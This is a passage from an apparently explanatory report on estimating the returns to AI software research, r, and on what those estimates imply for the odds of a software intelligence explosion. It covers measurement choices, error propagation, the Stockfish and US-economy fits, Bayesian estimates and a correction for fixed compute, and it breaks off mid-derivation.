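Some of the ideas behind OpenAI's progress came from outside the company. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. Language models depend on them, but the idea draws heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only one company's staff and chips, or only papers on language, leaves out such spillovers.

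Leaving out a group of researchers would not affect the estimate of r if the group grew as fast as the rest, since only growth rates enter the formula. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories, in both people and compute, so counting it would lower g_I and raise r. Erdil and colleagues describe the same effect in young fields generally, where narrow measures often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

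The size of the correction depends on how much outsiders contribute. Suppose they supply half of the useful research and their input grows at the sector-wide rate of 0.21, while laboratory input grows at 1.15. The combined rate is then 0.68, and r is about 70 per cent higher than it would be using laboratory figures alone. If outsiders supply only a tenth, the combined rate is 1.06 and r rises by less than 10 per cent.

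Ho and Whitfill also give a reason to favour the smaller correction. Ideas from outside the major companies may be much less useful, because it isn't clear that they work at the scale of the largest training runs. Companies own a growing share of the big computing clusters, and universities produce a shrinking share of notable models. These trends are evidence about who can build large models, but a university group can still have an idea that a company later tests at scale, and no one has measured how often that happens.

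### Matching the scope and the years

The numerator and denominator of r should describe the same research over the same years. Matching their scope can be hard enough to rule out a calculation. Erdil and colleagues recount how the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who estimated research returns in several industries, had to give up on estimating them for the falling price of light. Better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they didn't know how to count the research behind them.

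In AI, the more obvious mismatch is often between the years covered by the input and efficiency figures. Ho and Whitfill pair OpenAI input figures for 2022 to 2025 with an efficiency rate of 1.1, the rounded language-model rate for 2012 to 2023, so the two periods overlap by little more than a year. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar problem in his calculation, which measures staff growth from late 2022 but uses a main efficiency rate that starts only in April 2024.

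If both research input and software progress sped up after 2022, dividing the old efficiency rate by the new input rate makes r too low. A forecaster could instead pair the 2012–2023 efficiency rate with input growth over the same period. OpenAI's figures can't cover that period because it was founded in 2015, but paper counts can, and they seem to have grown much more slowly. Ho and Whitfill's central r for language models, 1.89, would imply input growth of a little under 0.6 if they had obtained it by simple division, but this is only a rough guide because they used a more elaborate statistical method. The other option is to keep the laboratory figures and use a recent efficiency rate, such as the 6x a year for the most capable models, though that rate has a wider margin of error.

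An estimate of r can be wrong even when the growth rates of input and efficiency cover the same years, because efficiency growth takes time to respond to a change in research input. Suppose λ and β are both one, so that r is one, and input growth jumps from 0.5 to 1.15. Under the Jones law, efficiency growth rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 after one year and 1.0 after two. A forecaster who divided current efficiency growth by current input growth would get an r of about 0.7 after one year and 0.9 after two. This kind of error is quite likely because the laboratories have expanded rapidly since 2022.

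### Research done by AI systems

A newer problem with headcounts is that they leave out the research AI systems now do. The evidence for this work comes mostly from the AI companies. According to self-reported figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The company rated 378 categories of task and weighted them by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings task by task.

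For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose AI's 26 per cent of the work is as valuable as the rest, and staff spend the time they save on other research. Labour input would then have grown by about 0.29 more than headcount in five months. With a labour share of a third, combined research input would have grown by about 0.1 more than the usual measures show. The same calculation applied to code would imply a roughly fivefold increase in labour, which is hard to believe because people write more code when it becomes easier to write, and writing code is only part of research.

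Cunningham and colleagues quote a more dramatic figure from OpenAI, which stated in July 2026 that the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the statement doesn't include the level it reached. Cunningham and colleagues think research input must now be growing much faster than before, but they still set g_I at 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, because they don't know the spending shares.

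Moving chips from experiments to coding agents doesn't by itself add much to a measure that already includes all research compute, because in a spending-weighted average the growth in one use roughly cancels the decline in the other. Such a measure still leaves out improvements in model quality, which allow more research to be done on the same chip. A headcount leaves out both these improvements and the chips. Both measures therefore understate the growth of research input and make r too high, whereas leaving out academia has the opposite effect.

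This hardly matters for efficiency estimates that end in 2023, because AI did little of the research behind the gains they measure, but it matters a great deal for anyone updating r with data from 2026. Good data on the other inputs are also scarce. Whitfill and Wu name research compute and wages as particular gaps in their own analysis. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much goes to running AI researchers.

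## Dividing the two rates and carrying the error through

Ho and Whitfill's laboratory figures give an r slightly below one. For the efficiency growth rate they use 1.1, the customary 3x a year for language models. For research input they use 1.15, the combined growth of OpenAI's staff and compute:

r = g_A / g_I = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

At this value, doubling research input multiplies efficiency by 1.94, so automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would fall just short of sustaining their own pace. With λ set to one, each doubling of efficiency would take about 3 per cent longer than the one before, which would be hard to tell from steady exponential growth. Correcting for experiment compute that stops growing lowers r much further. Ho and Whitfill's other estimate of r for language models, 1.89, is about twice as high, mainly because it measures research input by counting papers.

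The break-even rate is therefore 1.15, or 3.2x a year, which is a doubling every 7.2 months. The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is 3x a year, a doubling every 7.6 months. The two doubling times differ by only about ten days, and no method of measuring algorithmic progress is nearly that precise.

Small choices can therefore bring r up to one or move it further below. If compute makes up 59 per cent of research spending instead of 67 per cent, r is 0.99, and if it makes up 75 per cent, r is 0.93. Using the unrounded efficiency rate of 2.7x a year gives 0.86. Dividing the usual efficiency rate by the input rate of 1.10 that Cunningham and colleagues use gives exactly one.

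### Changing one rate at a time

Using a different efficiency estimate changes r much more. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This is 2.5x a year, or a g_A of 0.94, and dividing it by their input rate gives an r of 0.85. Their estimate covers more recent years than the customary rate, but it measures the saving at the performance of a seven-year-old model. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would include how well models do on practical tasks.

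Their own test of whether AI progress can accelerate by itself uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of overall model capability. They calculate that, for this to happen, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, which is also below the threshold, although they think the effect has been growing.

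By contrast, Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the source of the 10x-a-year guess, argues that earlier estimates of r relied on too low a rate of progress and that correcting this should raise them several-fold. In the division above, the correction only about doubles r, from 0.96 to 2.00. The post also lists an informal figure from Anthropic of 3x a year for post-training alone. If this multiplies with the 3x a year from pre-training, the total is 9x a year and r is 1.91. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure, and the post's author doubts that anyone should take it seriously.

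There are also reasons to doubt the 10x estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a rate of 10x a year would make it about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Part of the gain may come from better training data, and part from using older innovations in ever larger training runs. Dividing the whole gain by research input then credits researchers with improvements that came from bigger budgets. If half of the 10x gain, in log terms, came from larger training runs, r would fall from 2.00 back to 1. For the 6x estimate, a little over a third would be enough. These shares are plausible, since about nine tenths of the gain measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* depends on the size of the training run. Despite the higher rate, the post concludes that an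 explosion is less likely than it seemed before.

The table shows each efficiency estimate divided separately by two input rates, the combined rate of 1.15 and the rate of 0.85 for OpenAI's staff alone. For Ho and colleagues (2024), it uses the doubling time rounded to whole months, 8 months with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14.

| Efficiency estimate | g_A | r, labour and compute (g_I = 1.15) | r, staff alone (g_I = 0.85) |
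|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), slow end: 14 months | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: 2.2x | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Cunningham and colleagues: 700x over seven years | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), centre: 8 months | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Customary rate: 3x | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| *The Price of Progress*, running cost: 3.2x | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.38 |
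| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker: 3.6x | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), fast end: 5 months | 1.66 | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025): 6x | 1.79 | 1.56 | 2.11 |
| Epoch AI, guess: 10x | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| MIRI, median: 16x | 2.77 | 2.41 | 3.26 |
| MIRI, weighted average: 60x | 4.09 | 3.56 | 4.82 |

With the combined input rate, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The running-cost rate, which comes closest to measuring research work per unit of compute, gives 1.02, which is no more decisive than Ho and Whitfill's 0.96.

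When staff is the only input, nearly every estimate of r is above one, and the customary 3x gives 1.29. The efficiency data are the same, so this large change comes entirely from leaving compute out of the denominator. Other input measures spread the result further, and some give a high r without any change to the rate of algorithmic progress. Adjusting compute spending for falling hardware prices raises g_I to 1.33 and lowers r to 0.83. If outsiders supply half of the useful ideas, as in the earlier example, g_I is 0.68 and r is 1.62. Using growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which is 0.21, gives an r of 5.2.

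### From an interval to a probability

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, log r = log g_A − log g_I, and the usual rule for the variance of a difference gives

Var(log r) = Var(log g_A) + Var(log g_I) − 2 Cov(log g_A, log g_I)

Var is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the estimates of the two rates tend to be too high or too low together. The growth rates are already logarithms of yearly multipliers, so the formula takes a second logarithm. This suits the problem because errors in growth rates tend to be proportional. A doubling time estimated at 8 months could easily be 5 or 14, which differ from 8 by a similar factor.

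Suppose first that the input rate of 1.15 is exactly right and that the error in log g_A is normally distributed. A 95 per cent interval then spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the interval of 5 to 14 months implies a standard deviation of ln(14/5)/3.92, or 0.26. The break-even doubling time of 7.2 months is shorter than the central estimate of 8 months by 0.10 in log terms, or 0.39 standard deviations. The chance that the true doubling time is shorter still, and so that r exceeds one, is 35 per cent.

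Rounding affects even this figure. The unrounded central estimate of 8.4 months, with its interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, gives 31 per cent. Keeping the rounded interval but moving the central estimate to the usual 3x a year gives 43 per cent.

The input rate is uncertain too, but its error is largely a matter of judgement. One reasonable choice is a 95 per cent range that extends a factor of 1.5 in each direction, from 0.77 to 1.73. The range includes both the growth rate of OpenAI's staff and that of its compute after adjusting for prices. The standard deviation of log g_I is then 0.21. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of log r is the square root of 0.26² + 0.21², or 0.33. The 95 per cent range for r is then 0.47 to 1.74, and the probability that r exceeds one rises to 38 per cent.

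Because the central estimate of r is below one, less certainty about the inputs puts more of the distribution above one and so raises the forecast probability of an explosion. If the central estimate were above one, the same extra error would lower that probability. A forecast that moves towards 50 per cent may therefore reflect worse data rather than new evidence about AI.

Moving the centre of the distribution affects the probability more than widening it does. With staff growth as the denominator and the same interval of 5 to 14 months, the probability is 78 per cent. No reasonable amount of extra measurement error would produce that change.

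The 38 per cent figure holds only if the covariance is zero, which it probably isn't. Most efficiency estimates start from the improvement in performance and subtract the part due to more compute. If a researcher overestimates how fast compute grew, they subtract too much and g_A is too low. If they use the same compute figures in the denominator, g_I is too high. The covariance is then negative, which makes the error in r larger.

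Other errors partly cancel. A forecaster might leave gains from better training data out of the efficiency rate and leave the spending on that data out of research input. Both rates could then be too low, but their ratio would be less affected. Nobody knows which kind of error is more common. A correlation of 0.5 between the two log errors would lower the standard deviation of log r from 0.33 to 0.24 and put the probability that r exceeds one at 34 per cent. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the standard deviation to 0.41 and put the probability at 40 per cent. The correlation therefore has little effect on the probability that r exceeds one.

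### Disagreement between the estimates

The calculation so far accounts for the error within one efficiency estimate, but the choice of estimate affects r more. The interval of 5 to 14 months changes r by a factor of 2.8. The table has seven central estimates of training efficiency for language models from different analyses: 2.2x a year, 700x over seven years, 8 months, 3.6x, 6x, 10x and 16x. Switching between them changes r by up to a factor of 3.5, or 5.1 if MIRI's 60x replaces its 16x.

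Standard deviations give a fairer comparison than ranges, because a range depends only on its two most extreme values. The standard deviation of log g_A across the seven estimates is 0.44, compared with 0.26 for the error within the 8-month estimate. The variance across the estimates is therefore nearly three times the variance from error within that one.

This comparison assumes the original interval is accurate. The newer interval for the same estimate, 1.5x to 64x a year, implies a standard deviation of 0.59, which is larger than the disagreement between the estimates. Some of that disagreement could therefore be ordinary error that the original interval understated. Data on more models with known training compute would reduce that error but wouldn't resolve the rest of the disagreement, because the estimates cover different years and measure different kinds of progress. Cunningham and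 colleagues consider the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies to be one of the biggest unknowns, and data from the companies would help more than another analysis of public models.

### Mixing the estimates or reporting each one

Forecasters often combine conflicting estimates into one distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives the seven estimates equal weight, assigns each a standard deviation of 0.26, and divides them all by 1.15. The median r is then about 1.2, the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.5 to 3.2, and r has a 61 per cent chance of exceeding one.

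This is very close to a published forecast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress has a roughly 60 per cent chance of accelerating after the initial speed-up from automation. The match is partly luck, because Forethought also adjusted its estimate for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter over time.

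Most of the seven estimates behind the combined probability of 61 per cent give results far from it. Taken one at a time with the same error, three give a probability of 35 per cent or less, and three give more than 95 per cent. Only the 3.6x estimate, at 65 per cent, is near the combined figure. That figure is close to the share of central values above break-even, which is four of the seven, or 57 per cent. The estimates also aren't independent. The 10x guess was made after a review of several of the others, and leaving it out lowers the combined probability to 54 per cent.

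Using each estimate's own interval makes the probabilities less extreme. The 10x guess has an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, which is symmetric in g_A and implies an 82 per cent chance that r exceeds one. The running-cost rate, which isn't among the seven, gives a 52 per cent chance with its own interval. These forecasts still differ considerably, for reasons a reader could assess, such as whether training gains translate into research labour.

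A single distribution is useful for placing a bet or running a simulation, and it is better than picking one estimate. But it hides the choice that matters most, and it divides every efficiency rate by the same input rate, regardless of the years the efficiency rate covers. The paper counts behind Ho and Whitfill's higher r better match the years of the 8-month rate, so one of the three low estimates of r may be low only because of the input rate used. It is more informative to pair each efficiency rate with inputs from the same years, report the probability for each pair, and then show any weighted average along with its weights.

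### Errors in the division itself

Even when both rates are accurate, r will be wrong if the yearly multipliers are divided instead of the growth rates. Dividing 10x by 3.2x gives 3.1 instead of the correct 2.0, and dividing 60x by 3.2x gives about 19 instead of 3.6. This mistake never puts r on the wrong side of the threshold of one, because both ratios cross one at the same point. Near the threshold it is hard to notice, since dividing 3x by 3.2x gives 0.94 instead of 0.96. But it exaggerates how far the high estimates are above the threshold, and so how fast an explosion would be.

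Mixing two kinds of logarithm is worse, because it can put r on the wrong side of 1 and change the forecast's conclusion. Some forecasters express software progress in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. A rate of 4x a year is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, and dividing this by an input rate in natural-log units gives an r of 0.52 instead of the correct 1.21.

It is also a mistake to put a symmetric error on r, as in "0.9 plus or minus 0.5". Suppose g_A is 1.04 and the input rate is 1.15 plus or minus 0.5. The high input rate lowers r from 0.90 to 0.63, but the low one raises it to 1.60. The error on r becomes more lopsided as the low end of the input rate's range approaches zero.

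Erdil and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they estimated λ and β for the productivity of the American economy. Their estimate of r was 0.245, and refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data gave it a standard error of 17.4. They explain that r was roughly a ratio of two imperfectly correlated, normally distributed variables, and that the true standard error of such a ratio is infinite, so the figure of 17.4 depends on which samples they happened to draw. The problem came from samples with a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those samples, the standard error was 0.056.

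The mean is unreliable for the same reason. If the error in log r has a standard deviation of 0.59, as the newer interval implies, and the median r is 0.90, the mean r is 1.08. A forecaster who reported only the mean would put r above one, although the chance that r exceeds one is only 43 per cent. Reporting the median with an interval calculated in logs avoids this problem.

The division also assumes that efficiency has had time to adjust to the growth of research input. Erdil and colleagues show that dividing average growth rates still works when the two rates aren't both constant, if input has been rising continuously and λ is large enough. In the Jones law, A^β increases at a rate proportional to I^λ, so it works like a running total of past research effort. A smaller λ gives older research more weight in that total, so efficiency takes longer to reflect a new pace of research.

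In the earlier example of this lag, the true r is 1 and input growth jumps from 0.5 to 1.15. A forecaster who averages efficiency growth over the three years after the jump and divides it by 1.15 will get an r of 0.88 if λ is 2, 0.77 if λ is 1, and 0.64 if λ is 0.5. Under the same assumptions with λ at 1, a measured ratio of 0.96 would correspond to a true r of 1.24. The starting rate of 0.5 is illustrative, so 1.24 isn't a corrected estimate for OpenAI. Still, an adjustment of this size would reverse Ho and Whitfill's result.

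The error can also go the other way. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had a detailed record of both efficiency and research input. Dividing efficiency growth of 55 per cent a year by input growth of 23 per cent gives an r of about 2.4, far above the threshold. When they fitted a version of the Jones law to the full record, they got an r of 0.825.

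## Estimating r from historical series and from sparse data

Unlike an estimate from two average growth rates, the fit to Stockfish's full record takes into account whether progress sped up when research input rose and slowed as the engine improved. Few areas of software have records detailed enough for this. For AI itself, researchers usually have only a single average rate of progress, so their estimate of r depends partly on what they assume before looking at the data.

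### Fitting the Jones law to a full record

Solving the law between two dates, t₁ and t₂, gives

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I(t)^λ dt

The integral adds up research input between the two dates, and a λ below one means that doubling a year's input less than doubles its contribution. Each period with known efficiency growth and research input provides one equation. The law has three unknowns (λ, β and θ), so Erdil and colleagues need at least three periods, and a fourth to estimate the size of the random error.

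Extra periods of data help only if growth rates differ between them. If efficiency and research input both grow at constant rates, every period gives the same information, which determines the ratio λ/β but not either exponent on its own. To estimate λ separately, a researcher needs years in which research input departed from its trend.

The simplest way to fit the law is a linear regression of the logarithm of the growth rate on the logarithms of efficiency and research input. This fails if efficiency stalls or falls, because the growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. With plenty of data, Erdil and colleagues prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. This method requires an assumption about how luck affects research. Most changes to Stockfish make it slightly stronger, but in 2020 its developers added a small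 neural network for judging positions, and efficiency jumped. A model with only small random steps can give biased exponents when the record contains a jump like this, so Erdil and colleagues used one that allows occasional large steps upwards.

The efficiency data are 255 measurements of Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard scale of chess strength. Research input is the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the project's platform for trying out proposed changes. The best fit has a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476, with standard errors of 0.079 and 0.066. Their ratio, r, is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, r has about a 12 per cent chance of exceeding one. If the error is proportional, as errors in growth rates tend to be, the chance is just under 15 per cent.

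The record also provides some evidence that testing drives progress at all. A model in which tests have no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data, the model with tests made the remaining data about 16 times more probable than the other model did. They consider this evidence weaker than they would like, partly because developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas. In that case, some of the apparent effect of testing on progress would be an effect of expected progress on testing.

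The fitted exponents explain why dividing the growth rates gave 2.4 instead. With an r of 0.825, tests growing at 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of about 19 per cent a year, but Stockfish improved by 55 per cent a year. Under the Jones law, this means it still had many easy improvements left. Growth approaches the sustainable rate over roughly 1/(λ g_I) years, which here is 1/(0.392 × 0.23), or about 11 years. The whole record is about that long, so the 2.4 reflects a temporary burst of progress rather than the permanent return to research.

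### Converting chess ratings into compute

The estimate also depends on how the researchers converted Elo points into computing power. They assumed that a gain of ΔE points is equivalent to reducing the required compute by a factor of exp(ΔE/C), with C = 142.987, a value that a major contributor to Stockfish recommended. Doubling the computing power then corresponds to a gain of C ln 2, or about 99 points.

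Suppose the true constant is C′ instead. True efficiency is then A^(C/C′), and substituting this into the Jones law multiplies β by C′/C and leaves λ unchanged. The corrected value is therefore

r′ = r × C/C′

If the true constant is 10 per cent lower, r rises to 0.92, its standard error rises in the same proportion, and the chance that r exceeds one goes from 12 to 31 per cent. If the constant is 10 per cent higher, r is 0.75 and the chance is 3 per cent. r equals one when the constant is 118, which makes a doubling of compute worth 82 points. The published standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, since the researchers used the same constant in every refit.

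Using one constant also assumes that a doubling adds as many points to a strong engine as to a weak one. If it adds fewer to a strong engine, the formula understates the more recent gains. Progress then appears to slow more than it did, which makes the estimate of β too high and the estimate of r too low.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on Stockfish than on the other software estimates because its data are the best. Another advantage is that the Stockfish estimate concerns running efficiency, for which the threshold of one has its proper meaning. But chess programming may not resemble AI research, however good the data. And because Fishtest tests are experiments rather than researchers, the 0.825 is best read as a return to running more tests.

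### When research input and output rise together

A long record doesn't always give a precise estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues used yearly figures for the American economy from 1948 to 2014, which Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors had compiled. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors estimated 0.32, assuming that λ is one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.245 is close to both, but its standard error is 17.4.

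λ and β are hard to estimate separately because research input and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for separating them by 1 − ρ², so 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three. The best estimate of λ is 1.33 (standard error 0.82), and that of β is 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Six of the 100 resampled versions of the data gave a negative λ.

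A single resample with a β near zero and an r of about 175 would raise the standard error from almost nothing to 17.4. It would barely change the median, whether its r was 175 or 175,000. Percentiles are therefore safer to report than a standard error, but the width of the interval still matters. If the six resamples with a negative λ all fall at one end of the distribution, they affect a 90 per cent interval but not an 80 per cent one.

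Dropping those six resamples gives a median of 0.251 and a standard error of 0.056. That precision depends on assuming that more research never slows progress. The data provide little evidence that research has any effect, since a test of whether λ differs from zero gives a p-value of 0.13. Someone who already believes that research drives productivity can use the 0.25 estimate, but the record is weak evidence for anyone else. A forecaster who cites the record to show that returns are low is relying on that same belief.

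### Updating on a single growth rate

Most areas of software have no year-by-year record of efficiency. For these, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They began with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value is before the data are considered, and updated it on one average rate of progress. They did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that determine whether a logical formula can be made true) and linear programming (finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints). They measured research input by counting the authors who had published on each subject.

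They gave λ and β the same prior, a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows only positive values and has a very long upper tail. Each exponent has a prior median of one and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. The prior for r also has a median of one, with a 90 per cent range from 0.027 to 37.5, so before any data are used, r has an even chance of being above the threshold of one. The mean of this prior is infinite, which is another reason to report percentiles.

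The table gives the results. The growth rates of author numbers are implied by the published divisions, and the chances that r exceeds one are interpolated between the published percentiles.

| Domain | Efficiency doubling time | Doublings in the record | Growth in authors (g_I) | r by division | Median r (5th to 95th percentile) | Chance that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 88% |
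| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 4 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 78% |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 10 | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | over 95% |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 3 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 54% |

All four medians are above one, and the intervals are far narrower than the prior's. A single observation can narrow them this much partly because the researchers built the simple division into the prior. They scaled θ so that efficiency would typically start out growing at r times the growth rate of research input, because steady growth in both is common across many fields. When the model assumes something close to this, an observed growth rate is informative about r. The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are within 5 per cent of the divided values, but this agreement provides little independent support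 for the division because the prior already favours it.

Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of scale matters a lot. When progress is much slower than the assumed starting rate, the update tends to treat part of the shortfall as diminishing returns, which lowers r. Linear programming has the shortest record in terms of doublings, and its median is 29 per cent below the divided value. The top of its interval is more than 12 times the bottom, the largest ratio of the four. For computer vision, with 13 doublings, the ratio is only about three. The data raised linear programming's chance of exceeding the threshold only from 50 to 54 per cent.

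SAT solvers have the highest r because their field grew slowly, with the number of authors rising by only about 8 per cent a year. Their efficiency grew at little more than a third of the rate for computer vision. Dividing by such a small growth rate makes r sensitive to modest errors in that rate. If relevant research actually grew 0.05 faster in log units, for instance because researchers in neighbouring fields contributed, the r obtained by division would fall from 4.17 to 2.6 for SAT solvers and from 1.51 to 0.89 for linear programming, but only from 1.45 to 1.34 for computer vision.

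The efficiency rate for SAT solvers is also very rough. Johannes Fichte and his co-authors concluded in 2020 that better algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware to get the figure in the table. An r of 3.5 from such a rough calculation shouldn't carry much weight in a forecast about AI.

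The prior also helps to explain the puzzling values of λ. The median λ is above one in all four domains, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. The data mostly determine the ratio of λ to β, and because the prior treats the two exponents alike, a high ratio raises λ and lowers β. For SAT solvers, for example, λ is 2.14 and β is 0.65. In computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, so the median of 1.41 is little evidence that λ is above one. Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves (2020) reviewed many economic estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, which points to a λ below one. These exponents are a poor basis for forecasts of how fast an explosion would unfold, which depend on λ − β.

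If the division overestimated r for computer vision by the same factor as for Stockfish, the true value would be about 0.5, below the 90 per cent interval. This seems unlikely, because research input grew much faster in computer vision. Even with Stockfish's λ of 0.392, growth in computer vision would approach its sustainable rate over about four years of the ten-year record. With the median λ of 1.41, it would take little more than one year. The same formula gives 11 years of a 20-year record for linear programming, so the division is less trustworthy there.

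### Adding the error in the efficiency rate

The published intervals leave out error in the measured rate of progress because Erdil and colleagues entered each doubling time as a single number. Their model has a random term, but it represents luck in research, which affects progress itself rather than how accurately it is measured. The intervals also leave out error in the author counts.

This omission is important for computer vision because the doubling time of nine months has a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Suppose that r changes in proportion to the efficiency rate and that this error is independent of the others. If both errors are normal in logs, the 90 per cent interval for r widens from 0.82–2.42 to about 0.56–3.7, and the chance that r exceeds one falls from 88 to about 74 per cent. This estimate of r particularly influences forecasts because Forethought draws heavily on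 the 2024 figures.

Including the extra error also makes the prior matter more. Erdil and colleagues recommend vague priors, partly to avoid counting evidence twice. For example, someone who expects high returns because AI has improved quickly shouldn't put that expectation into the prior and then update on the same improvement. A prior based on evidence from other fields avoids this problem. A sceptical forecaster might start from the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, and be 95 per cent confident that the value for AI software is within a factor of four of it. Combining this prior with the published estimate for computer vision gives a median r of about 1.1, or about 0.8 when the error in the efficiency rate is included.

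The sceptic's prior is debatable because a whole economy is very different from a young field of software. But it is no less reasonable than a prior that gives r an even chance of exceeding one, and a forecaster who uses either should say so. The median stays above the threshold under both priors with the published interval, but with the wider interval, whether it does depends on the prior.

### Paper counts and language models

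Ho and Whitfill extended the Bayesian method to language models, counting papers instead of the authors counted in the earlier work. They included papers that the OpenAlex database labels as both natural language processing and deep learning, and repeated the analysis for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their central estimate for language models, 1.89, is the highest of the three and the only one whose 90 per cent credible interval lies entirely above one.

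The lowest of their three central estimates is 1.2, compared with 1.44 for computer vision and 1.58 for reinforcement learning in the earlier work. At least one of those two fields therefore has a noticeably lower r in the newer analysis. Changes like this are hard to judge because a single growth rate isn't enough to test whether papers or authors predict progress better. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that they also lacked the data to compare their choice of subject labels with alternatives.

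The language-model estimate also starts from a single average rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill assume that software improved at a constant rate, though they consider the evidence for this quite weak. Uncertainty in the rate alone is enough to widen the range for r to include values below one. If the median for r is 1.89 and the rate is as uncertain as the newer interval of 1.5x to 64x a year implies, r has about a 14 per cent chance of being below one, before adding any error from the paper counts or the Bayesian model. The estimate still favours an r above one, but less firmly than an interval entirely above one suggests.

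Every estimate in this section also assumes that the Jones law has the right form, and a single growth rate isn't enough to test that. The law sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even over five minutes. Ho and Whitfill think this is implausible because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. In the four sparse cases, research input grew by at most 0.64 log units a year, or about 1.9x a year. An explosion could multiply it by orders of magnitude within a few years, which is far outside the range of the data.

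The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different law, in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research can achieve, so adding a huge number of researchers can't produce a huge improvement at once. In his July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, he argues that models of an intelligence explosion lack a parameter for how well researchers can divide their work and recombine the results. His law is harder to estimate than the Jones law, which already has more parameters than a single growth rate can identify.

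## Correcting for compute that does not grow

Nearly all estimates of r for AI use data from years when research compute was growing fast, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, automated researchers would have to work without that growth. The usual r measures the effect of doubling both labour and experiment compute, but efficiency gains on fixed chips double only the labour.

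### The Cobb-Douglas correction

The simplest way to separate the two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

I = L^α K^(1−α)

L is cognitive labour, K is experiment compute and α is the labour share, which stays the same however much labour there already is. Putting this into the Jones law gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) (L^α K^(1−α))^λ

On a steady path in the past, β g_A = λ(α g_L + (1−α) g_K), which gives the usual r = λ/β. After full automation, labour rises in proportion to efficiency (L = cA) while K stays the same. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), and it rises only if αλ is greater than β. The fixed-compute returns are therefore

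r_cog = αλ/β = α g_A / (α g_L + (1−α) g_K)

and an explosion requires r_cog above one. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI are a labour share of a third, staff growth of 0.85, compute growth of 1.3 and efficiency growth of 1.1. These give an r_cog of about 0.32, compared with an r of 0.96 before the correction. With λ set to one, each doubling of efficiency would take about 64 per cent longer than the one before, so progress would clearly slow down.

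Setting r_cog to one gives the break-even rate:

g_A = g_L + ((1−α)/α) g_K = 0.85 + 2 × 1.3 = 3.45

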